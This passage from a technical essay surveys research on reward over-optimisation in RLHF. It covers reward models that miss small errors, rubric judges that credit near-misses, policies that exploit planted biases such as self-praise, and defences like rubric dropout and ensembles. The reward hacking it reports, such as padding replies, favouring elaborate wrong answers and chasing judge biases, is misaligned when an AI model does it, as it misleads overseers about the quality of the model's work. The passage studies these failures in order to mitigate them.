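The difference in score can't be larger than the length of v times the distance between the two internal states. If the two versions of the eyebrow joke produce almost identical internal states, they will get almost identical scores, unless v is very large. Training can push the internal states apart, but only if it includes comparisons where a small change like this decided the rater's choice.

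When the range of acceptable replies is narrow, few comparisons pair an acceptable reply with an unacceptable one. If 1% of the starting policy's replies are acceptable, only about 2% of random pairs contain one of each. A dataset with 64,832 comparisons, the number that Stiennon and colleagues released, would contain about 1,300 such pairs. If 20% of the replies were acceptable, it would contain about 20,700.

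The set of good answers also changes from prompt to prompt. Politeness looks much the same in every reply, so thousands of comparisons can teach a reward model to recognise it. But ending on the word "surprised" works for one joke and almost no others. The reward model has to learn what makes an ending funny, and each comparison provides only a little evidence about that.

With too little data, the reward model learns a smoothed version of quality, in which each reply's score is roughly an average over its neighbours. If the averaging has a normal distribution with spread s, a peak with height H and width w shrinks to

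height after smoothing = H · w / √(w² + s²)

Suppose that s is 1 and that, far from the best reply on the line, there is a broad region of bland replies (w = 3) with a quality of 0.5 at its centre. Smoothing lowers the bland peak to 0.47. If the best reply has a width of 2, its smoothed height is 0.89, still above the bland peak. If its width is 1/3, its height drops to 0.32, below the bland peak. The reward model then gives its highest score to a reply far from the best one, because the best reply's neighbours are so bad.

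More data can fix this by making the score finer. At s = 1/3, the narrow peak has a height of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the bland one. But if replies vary in five independent ways and the reward model has to learn each region separately, making the score three times as fine takes about 3⁵, or 243, times as many comparisons.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a large reward model. Its training starts from a language model that already distinguishes a boss from an employee and "loved" from "liked", so it doesn't need separate comparisons for each case. How much this helps would have to be measured.

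### The KL cost of a bad ending

The KL penalty provides little protection here, because it takes no account of how good a reply is. Suppose that the reference model ends the eyebrow joke with "annoyed" 20% of the time. A policy that always ends it that way, and changes nothing else, has a KL divergence of

log(1 / 0.2) = 1.6 nats

The figure would be the same whether the ending were brilliant, dull or cruel. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.08 points of reward, so even a small scoring error in favour of "annoyed" can outweigh it. The successful summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues had divergences of 14 and 18 nats, enough for about nine and eleven such choices per reply, respectively.

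A harmless change can increase the KL divergence far more. Opening every reply with a phrase that the reference model uses once in a thousand replies adds 6.9 nats, even if readers don't mind the phrase. The penalty can also be larger for the good ending than for the bad one. Punchlines are usually unexpected, so the reference model might end the joke with "surprised" only 5% of the time. Making that ending certain would add 3.0 nats, nearly twice as much as making "annoyed" certain.

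Gao and colleagues also remark, when discussing KL divergence as a measure of optimisation, that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could substantially change a policy's behaviour on a small KL budget. They don't test how often PPO finds such changes.

Tasks where a small change turns a good answer into a bad one are especially vulnerable to reward over-optimisation, because an answer that narrowly fails often resembles a good one, and the reference model may write it nearly as often.

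### How well reward models detect small edits

Stiennon and colleagues' reward models often detected small but important changes, which the smoothing argument implies they would overlook. When the researchers swapped the roles of people in summaries, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 97.2% of the time.

In one study, labellers tried to improve summaries with minimal edits. The smaller reward model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time, and the larger one did so 82.8% of the time. Other people chose the edited version 84.1% of the time, without knowing which one it was. In one case, changing "she loved me" to "she liked me" raised the score by 0.82, which corresponds to a 69% chance that a rater would choose the new version.

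The reward models undervalued edits that made a summary shorter. When an improvement removed words, the larger model preferred the new version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. An appendix with slightly different totals reports almost the same rates for edits that added words (89.2% for the model and 88.6% for people). The reward model evidently recognised many small improvements, but its bias towards length made it miss some that shortened the summary.

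Some of the reward model's errors were plain mistakes of meaning. One post was about a friend who smashed the writer's phone on seeing a picture of a tarantula. A summary ended with the writer losing a good friend, and when a labeller corrected "friend" to "phone", the score fell by 0.64. This example comes from a sample of edits that all changed the score by more than 0.5, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes occur.

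Later tests were designed to be harder. In *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), each pair consists of a correct reply and a wrong one from the same language model, so a reward model can't find the correct reply by detecting which one came from a stronger model. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

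The benchmark includes each reply in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Its "hard" score counts only the comparisons where the wrong reply has the more elaborate style. The reward model with the best overall average in 2024 was right in 46.6% of these, slightly worse than guessing.

Newer reward models do much better. The strongest version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), with 8 billion parameters, scored 93.5% on the same hard comparisons. Its developers trained it on 26 million curated comparisons, about 400 times as many as in the summarisation dataset, plus discarded pairs whose labels they had reversed. More data wasn't enough by itself, since a version with 0.6 billion parameters scored only 54.8% after training on the same 26 million comparisons.

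Judging whether a reply follows precise instructions remained difficult. On a benchmark where the reward model picks the best of several replies, the strongest version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* chose correctly 67.8% of the time when the replies differed in whether they obeyed a specific instruction, compared with 97.3% on safety. A reply that breaks one instruction may be excellent in every other way, so this test comes close to the narrow case in the width model.

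Judge models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, have not solved the problem either. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one to list the differences between two replies, separate the important ones from matters of style, and only then decide. They argue that a few specific differences often settle which reply is better, and that a judge trained only on the final choice may learn to rely on length or formatting instead. Their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 76.1% on *RM-Bench* overall and 73.1% on its chat questions. That beat the other models in their comparison, but the comparison left out *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which scored 96.0% overall.

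All these edit tests may slightly overstate how well reward models catch a policy's errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models on replies with factual errors, some from language models instructed to make subtle mistakes and others from models that made mistakes unprompted. The unprompted errors were harder for the reward models to detect. A policy's mistakes during PPO are also unprompted, and PPO favours the ones that score well. A 97.2% success rate on reversed roles therefore doesn't mean that only 2.8% of an optimised policy's role errors will escape the reward model.

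### Rewordings that keep the meaning

A reward model can also give different scores to two equally good wordings of an answer. PPO responds to any difference in score, so it will learn whichever wording scores higher.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured this by altering pairs of replies from an older benchmark in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors or putting spaces around punctuation. They usually changed both replies in a pair, so the better one should have stayed better. All the leading reward models they tested became less accurate. In the mathematics pairs, every correct answer happened to appear in a box and every wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had evidently been relying partly on the format to pick the correct answer.

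Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own in the standard way and found that paraphrasing alone reduced its accuracy by between 4.9 and 11.8 percentage points, depending on the kind of task. They then trained another version to give each reply and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding a term to the loss:

α · (r(x, y) − r(x, paraphrase of y))²

| Conversations | Standard, original pairs | Standard, altered pairs | With the extra term, original pairs | With the extra term, altered pairs |
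|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| With subtle differences | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |

The extra term made the reward model less erratic but lowered its accuracy on the original pairs, which may be a small sign of a real conflict. The term smooths the score, which helps when wording doesn't matter and could hurt when it does. For example, a paraphrase of the eyebrow joke that ends "She seemed taken aback" keeps the literal meaning but loses the joke. Still, Wu and colleagues found that the smoother reward model selected better replies overall, according to a language-model judge.

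Wording still affects newer reward models. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that changes in a reply's style reduced their confidence more than noise in the user's request did.

A reward model can score reworded answers consistently and still miss errors. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two reward models that score mathematical reasoning step by step. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier changed most scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many solutions kept high scores after the researchers corrupted the reasoning. One of the models also gave high scores to many solutions paired with the wrong question.

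### The same reply in a different context

Reward models score each reply together with its prompt, so in principle they can learn that a comforting sentence suits one patient and not another. Early tests suggested that they made poor use of the prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, collected pairs of similar prompts that needed different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asked for the primary colours in additive colour models and the second asked for those in subtractive ones. Given one prompt and both answers, 7-billion-parameter reward models scored the right answer higher 53.6% of the time, while people chose it 82.8% of the time.

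In a second test, the reward models scored one answer with each of the two prompts, and the correct pairing got the higher score 49.4% of the time. The 53.6% is the more relevant result, because PPO relies on the reward model to identify which answer suits a given prompt. PPO doesn't depend on how scores for different prompts compare, which reward-model training doesn't determine. Shen and colleagues raised the 53.6% only to 57.3%, but they report that policies trained with more consistent reward models gave more useful replies.

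*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question from the input changed the scores of solutions to maths problems relatively little. Changing the numbers in the question had the largest effect, particularly on simple word problems, because the solution then contradicted the question. The scores seemed to depend mainly on whether the text was consistent. If a counselling reward model worked like this, it might give a low score to a reply that got the patient's name wrong but not to one that offered the wrong kind of comfort.

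Many Reddit posts in the data used by Stiennon and colleagues ask for advice, so a summary can reasonably end with "What should I do?" To check their reward models, they added this question to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where it usually doesn't belong. The smaller model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3% of the time, while the larger one did so 74.5% of the time. The smaller model had apparently learned to reward the question without learning which posts it suits.

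Emotional context has a less predictable effect. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) gave three reward models identical replies with different psychological profiles of the user. A vulnerable profile could raise a reply's score in one model and lower it in another. Harry and colleagues treat this as a fault. The score should change if a reply suits a calm user but not a panicking one, but the three models can't all be right about the direction. A change that affects every reply to a user equally would do no harm in PPO, because the advantages would stay the same. The result would matter for training if the profile changed which reply scored highest.

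*EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested that more directly. It gave reward models a description of a user's values and preferred style, along with two replies, one of which clearly suited that user better. The pairs were selected so that perfect accuracy was possible, but even with the full description, the best reward model was right only 75% of the time.

Giving a reward model examples of a user's past choices may not solve this. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reversed those choices, so that rejected replies appeared as preferred ones. Few of the reward models' correct predictions changed. The models used the examples, but they may have relied on cues such as the topics the user had asked about rather than on what the user had liked.

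### When a score is nearly flat

In the Schrödinger example, the right and wrong answers scored 4.48 and 4.47. A near-tie like this doesn't cause over-optimisation by itself. At β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by only about 1.2, so PPO would leave the mistake about as common as before instead of correcting it.

Answers start to get worse when some other feature of the reply breaks the tie. The longer wrong answer scored 0.18 points more than the right one, enough to multiply its odds by about 37. The reward model's bias towards length decides the outcome because the difference that matters hardly affects the score. Tasks where a small change ruins the answer but barely changes the score are therefore the most vulnerable to shortcuts that harm other tasks more slowly.

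GRPO can make near ties more harmful because it divides each score's distance from the group mean by the spread of scores in the group. If two replies score 4.48 and two score 4.47, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 8 and 2. If the 0.01 difference is noise, it affects the update for that prompt as much as a real difference of 6 would. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving less weight to replies whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model.

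### Why reinforcement learning works in mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning has been very successful in mathematics and code, even though a single wrong sign can ruin a proof and a missing bracket can stop a program from running. This is a serious objection to blaming over-optimisation on sensitivity to small changes. If that sensitivity were enough to make reinforcement learning fail, mathematics and code should be among the worst cases.

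A program that checks for the answer 77 gives no reward to a reply ending in 78. The reward has a narrow peak in the same place as true quality, so e is zero and the width doesn't matter. The checker also doesn't score style, so any correct derivation can earn the reward, however long or awkward.

Sensitivity causes a different problem in these tasks, because a policy that rarely succeeds rarely receives a reward. If 1% of its attempts are correct, a group of eight attempts will include a correct one less than 8% of the time, so most groups provide no training signal. This can slow or stall training, but it doesn't push the policy towards wrong answers.

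The protection depends on how complete the check is. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a program also decided the reward, but it ran only two easy tests, so wrong programs could pass and earn a high reward.

Learned rewards were also unreliable for mathematics and code, at least in 2024. On the hard comparisons in *RM-Bench* that year, the leading reward model was right 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code, well below chance. Liu and colleagues used known answers and tests to establish which replies were correct, so human disagreement can't explain the result. A policy trained on such a reward model could have learned to write more elaborate wrong answers.

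A reward model with enough capacity and suitable data can distinguish good answers from bad ones that differ only slightly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* averages 93.5% on the hard comparisons across four domains, so it must score at least 74% in both mathematics and code.

PPO can also improve code even when the learned reward is imperfect. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten programs for each of 164 problems and compared the reward model's scores with test results. The reward model was more reliable at high and low scores than at middling ones. Programs that are almost correct might well score in the middle, although the experiment did not examine them separately. The team had also trained the reward model on pairs whose text differed as much as possible, so few pairs differed by only a small edit.

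Zhang and colleagues then changed which samples PPO learned from. Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring programs for each problem raised the agreement between average scores and average correctness (R²) from 0.886 to 0.952 for the fine-tuned model. Keeping only the highest-scoring programs reduced it to 0.454. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the top scores lie close together, but the drop also suggests that the reward model separated good programs from bad ones better than it ranked the best. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring programs improved results on programming benchmarks, with the largest gains on difficult competition problems.

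### Which combination causes the trouble

Sensitivity to small changes is most dangerous when the reward model's error is as large as the acceptable region is wide, and the spoiled reply scores higher than the good one and is already fairly common. PPO reinforces the spoiled reply because it scores higher. Its initial frequency makes it easy to sample and lets PPO favour it with only a small increase in KL divergence. A narrow region mainly makes good replies hard to find if the reward is exact, and a moderate error usually does little harm if the region is wide.

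This explains why subjective domains differ so much. Role reversals ruin a summary, but they contradict the post, and reward models usually detect them. A counselling reply may depend on something the patient only implied, and a joke may depend on timing that the prompt doesn't specify. Reward models probably do worse in these cases, but the edit tests above don't check this because they mostly cover facts, reasoning and explicit instructions.

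None of these experiments varies sensitivity alone. Mathematics and counselling differ in how narrow the range of acceptable answers is, but also in the source of the reward, the amount of data and how much raters agree. *RM-Bench* and the edit tests evaluate reward models on fixed replies, so they don't measure how the models' errors affect PPO training.

A cleaner experiment could use a gold reward that lets researchers adjust the width of the region of good answers, such as a score for how closely a story matches a hidden target. They could train proxy reward models of the same size on the same number of comparisons at several widths, then run PPO against each and track the gold reward. The starting policies would need similar gold rewards, because narrowing the region lowers the starting quality and leaves fewer informative comparisons. If the width model is right, narrower regions should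 shorten the period of good performance and make the gold reward fall more steeply after its peak.

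## Scoring with written rubrics instead of a preference model

A preference model has to learn from comparisons why people chose one reply over another, whereas a written rubric lists the criteria in advance. A judge model, usually a general-purpose language model, checks a reply against each criterion, and the weighted result becomes the reward.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

For the patient who has just admitted to ignoring their father's calls on the night he died, a clinician might write four criteria for the counsellor's next reply, with a negative weight on the one that describes a fault. Suppose reply A recognises how heavily the missed calls must weigh on the patient and asks what that evening was like. Reply B says "You did everything you could", gives the number of a bereavement helpline and asks how the patient has been coping.

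| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges guilt about the missed calls | 4 | yes | no |
| Asks an open question | 2 | yes | yes |
| Mentions where to find more support | 1 | no | yes |
| Offers comfort that ignores the missed calls | −3 | no | yes |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

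reward = (weight of good criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

where the weights of faults count as positive numbers. Reply A earns (4 + 2 + 3)/10 = 0.9 and reply B earns (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3. Most work on rubric rewards then trains the policy with GRPO.

Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand is slow. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, based on a reference answer. They used these rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% after training with a judge that gave each reply an overall mark without a rubric. Much of the benefit depended on the reference answers. Training with rubrics written without them gave 32.0%, hardly better than the 31.7% from a judge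 that had the reference answer but no rubric.

Advocates expect rubrics to be harder to exploit for several reasons. Gunjal and colleagues point out that preference models tend to pick up length, formatting and raters' biases, whereas a criterion about missed calls gives no points for length as such. Narrow questions are also easier to answer consistently than a question about overall quality. Finally, a developer can see where the points came from. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a comparison combines every consideration into one choice, while a rubric identifies the criteria that a reply failed.

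### Errors in applying the rubric

The judge still has to decide whether a reply meets each criterion, and training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. To measure how much this matters, Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on either about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded replies against the same rubrics but took no part in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both.

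Every 25 training steps, the team collected replies to 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points, and all three panel judges reject 13 of those points, the rate is 65%.

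| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, early and late in training | 39%, 65% | 63%, 75% |
| Strong judge, range during training | 15–21% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the exploitation rate, so the problem isn't confined to small policies.

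The change in the share of new credit that is mistaken is more informative than its level, because even a policy that learned nothing would write slightly different replies at each check, and an unreliable judge would wrongly credit some of them. One reason the share can rise is that real improvements run out, so mistakes make up more of the new credit. Whatever the reason for the rise, further training against that judge brings less and less real progress.

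HealthBench tested the policies with different rubrics and a different grader. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. If HealthBench is a fair measure of quality, the weak-judge policy was over-optimised in the strict sense.

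Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds. In 36% of cases the reply met only part of a criterion, as when a counsellor has to acknowledge the guilt and ask about it but does only one. In 35% the judge accepted something the reply only implied. For example, it might count "That must have been a hard night" as acknowledging guilt. In 29% the judge accepted a reply that was on the right topic but missed the precise point, such as a general remark about grief. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. All three reward replies that nearly meet a criterion, and such replies do the most damage in sensitive tasks.

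The panel can also be wrong. On about 3,200 criteria per domain labelled by human experts, the panel's members and the strong training judge all scored about 80 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts passes and failures equally. The weak judge scored about 75. When the panel rejects a criterion, an expert would therefore probably, but not certainly, reject it too.

### A stopping signal without a panel

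Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write replies, and compare the probability of those replies with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)] / number of tokens in y

over replies y written with the rubric in the prompt. The gap is negative on average and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it.

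Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's reward kept rising until almost the end, so it gave no useful signal to stop. The comparison works because the rubric is very helpful when the policy can see it. In medicine, the original model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt, about twice the best score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without one. But a gap near zero only means that the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so the measure can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

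### Omissions in the rubric

Suppose another reply to the grieving patient acknowledges the guilt, asks an open question, mentions a helpline and avoids false comfort, but is nine paragraphs long and includes a lecture on the stages of grief. It scores 1.0, higher than reply A. The judge has applied the rubric correctly, because no criterion covers length or lecturing.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem in the medical run with the strong judge. Using the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's replies to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's replies on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02.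 The average reply grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that a reply could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the policy's success on the criteria for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on those for avoiding things fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways it can go wrong, and a longer answer has more chances to include a listed fact. This evidence is correlational, since the team didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

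The size of the disagreement also depends on the judges' instructions. The judges without the rubric still received a list of five qualities, including conciseness, and were told to rate a long reply with several errors below a shorter accurate one. No people compared the replies. Doctors or patients might have minded the length less, although they would presumably have minded the errors.

HealthBench is a weak check for omissions because it also uses rubrics. The strong-judge policy's HealthBench score rose by nearly half, but the judges without a rubric rated this policy 0.24 points below the original model overall on HealthBench prompts.

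With a stronger training judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But a better judge can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric, so developers have to add one or change the weights.

Adding up points is also a problem in sensitive tasks, because minor merits can make up for a serious fault. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but also offers empty comfort still scores 0.7. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the whole reward to zero when a reply fails an essential criterion. They also use a program to verify any criterion with a checkable value. Such values are common in their tasks, which involve answering questions about images, but a counselling rubric would have few of them.

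### Judges with a known bias

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to trace a policy's bad habit to its cause. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. Their reward was

reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the reply and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the reply itself and a rigid layout. The team recorded the plain rubric score separately, which let them see when the policy began to chase the bonus. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on instruction-following and health tasks, making eight combinations of task and bias.

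The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. Exploitation began at step 68 for blessings in health replies and at step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. It generally began sooner if the feature tended to appear in successful replies during the first 60 steps. Training that reinforces successful replies also reinforces whatever appears in them, so the policy produces the feature more often and receives the bonus more often. Six cases are few, but the same pattern held when the team changed the size of the bonus. In the two combinations without exploitation, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to come across it during training.

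The damage also varied with the type of bias. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. It rose slightly with a bonus for certain words, to 44.4, and with a bonus for blessings, to 43.2. A bonus of 0.5 is a very strong bias, since the team counted a rubric score above 0.5 as success. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how often it happens with an ordinary judge.

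Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searched the training logs for signs of exploitation, without access to the separate scores. It found the start of exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six, probably because a stylistic habit is easier to spot by comparing early replies with late ones.

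### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random selection of criteria each time it calculates the reward. It scores all replies to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. A habit such as adding a helpline number to every reply earns points only when the criterion that rewards it remains.

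The team trained policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, about 20 times as expensive, graded replies on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest policy peaked at 31.2% in medicine around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same replies rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

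| Domain and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8B | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4B | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. With 50% dropout, the largest policy still lost 16.4 points in science. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who could afford the stronger judge and stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout. Most of the figures come from single runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, the score was 23.1% instead of 26.2%, which erased the gain. The science results are more convincing because every dropout setting improved on the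 baseline.

Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure, independent 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together removes all three half the time, which raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the team's comparisons. However, dropping too many criteria hurts performance, and at 60% dropout the medical score was lower than without dropout. Dropout also cannot reward a quality that the rubric never mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training, as a complement to dropout.

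### The case for keeping preference models

A preference model can learn from judgments that people can't explain. A reader may know that a joke isn't funny, or that a comforting sentence sounds cold, without being able to write a criterion that detects the fault. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that the elements of a story depend on one another, since a character's psychology shapes the plot, so scoring them separately and adding up the scores misses much of what makes the story good. A story may also succeed in a way that the rubric's writers did not foresee.

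Counselling raises a related problem. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most rubric methods reward the same things throughout a conversation, but someone may need reassurance at first, then understanding, and only later advice. The grieving patient, for example, may not be ready for an open question in the first few minutes.

Direct comparisons suggest that the better choice depends on the task. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used checklists and preference models to choose training pairs for DPO. On requests with explicit constraints, checklist training raised the share of replies that met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, while a leading preference model lowered it to 69.5%. On general requests, the same preference model raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.2% to 41.5%, while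 checklists raised it only to 37.1%. Checklists have an obvious advantage when the request spells out what the user wants, but even then, early versions of the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, until the researchers added a general criterion against it.

In fiction, a fixed rubric can stop providing useful guidance during training. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found that the reward under a fixed rubric rose almost to its maximum while the stories did not consistently improve. Results were better when they compared stories in pairs and added a criterion every 100 steps, giving the newest one half the weight. People preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. A language-model judge preferred them 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for stories from a policy trained on a fixed rubric.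 Because the method changes both the comparisons and the schedule, and the human evaluation didn't include a preference model, the study doesn't show whether rubrics or preference models work better for fiction.

Defenders of rubrics reply that developers can inspect a rubric and correct it. For example, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports that readers agreed closely on essays' total scores (0.821, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on whether the Korean sounded natural (0.231). Two criteria about form accounted for 44.7% of the language models' lead over the students. A single preference score would have hidden both facts. A rubric is also easier to correct. A developer who notices that a counselling policy's replies have started to sound like lectures can add a criterion against lecturing, whereas correcting a preference model may take thousands of new comparisons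 and create new faults.

But somebody has to notice the lecturing before adding a criterion against it, and the judge may misapply that criterion. Poor criteria can also make judging worse. *C2* (2026) found that a judge trained on preferences became less accurate when it used rubrics it had generated itself.

The two approaches can be combined. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics that fit people's choices between research reports. About 22% of the resulting criteria are penalties. These rubrics can capture only the preferences that the model puts into words. Developers can instead keep the preference model and subtract points for faults described in writing, as Baldo and colleagues did with penalties written during training. The preference model can then reward qualities that nobody has described,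 while developers have a list of known faults that they can read and change.

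## Correcting the reward model and limiting trust in it

A written penalty only works once somebody has described the fault, so developers also need remedies that work without a description. Depending on why the reward is wrong, they can lower uncertain scores, replace an outdated reward model, or limit how strongly training optimises for the score.

### Scores that reward models disagree about

One way to find uncertain scores is to train several reward models on the same comparisons. They should agree about replies that resemble the data, but they may extrapolate differently to unfamiliar ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined the scores of such an ensemble in three ways. They took the mean, took the lowest score, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

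variance-penalised score = mean − λ · variance

The invented scores below are for four summaries of the post about the girlfriend, with λ at 0.5.

| Summary | True quality | Scores from three models | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Apologetic | 0 | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Blunt | 2 | 2.8, 1.9, 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.43 |
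| Padded | 0 | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

One model badly overrates the apologetic summary, enough to lift its mean score above that of the plain one. Both cautious scores correct this. But taking the lowest score also puts the blunt summary, the best of the four, below the plain one, because cautious scoring penalises unusual replies whether they are good or bad. All three models overrate the padded summary by about the same amount, so it ranks first under every rule. Coste and colleagues state that taking the lowest score is safe as long as at least one member of the ensemble does not overestimate the reply.

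The models also need a common zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't set. If one model scored every output three points lower than the others did, the lowest score would nearly always come from that model.

To test the method, Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, and in some runs the team flipped a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement between raters. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 3,000 steps.

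Without a KL penalty, both cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it with almost no loss in gold score. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels required a coefficient of 0.2, which prevented much of the improvement. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training on the mean score, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently moved the policy towards replies that some of the models overrated.

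Like the earlier test with two reward models, an ensemble can't detect a bias that all its members learn from the same comparisons. Its members would also give similar scores to replies on which people's tastes differ, because with enough data each learns the same average of those preferences. Ono and colleagues cite a study by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), which found that policies still exploited misleading features when every member of an ensemble rewarded them.

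### Updates that a small change would reverse

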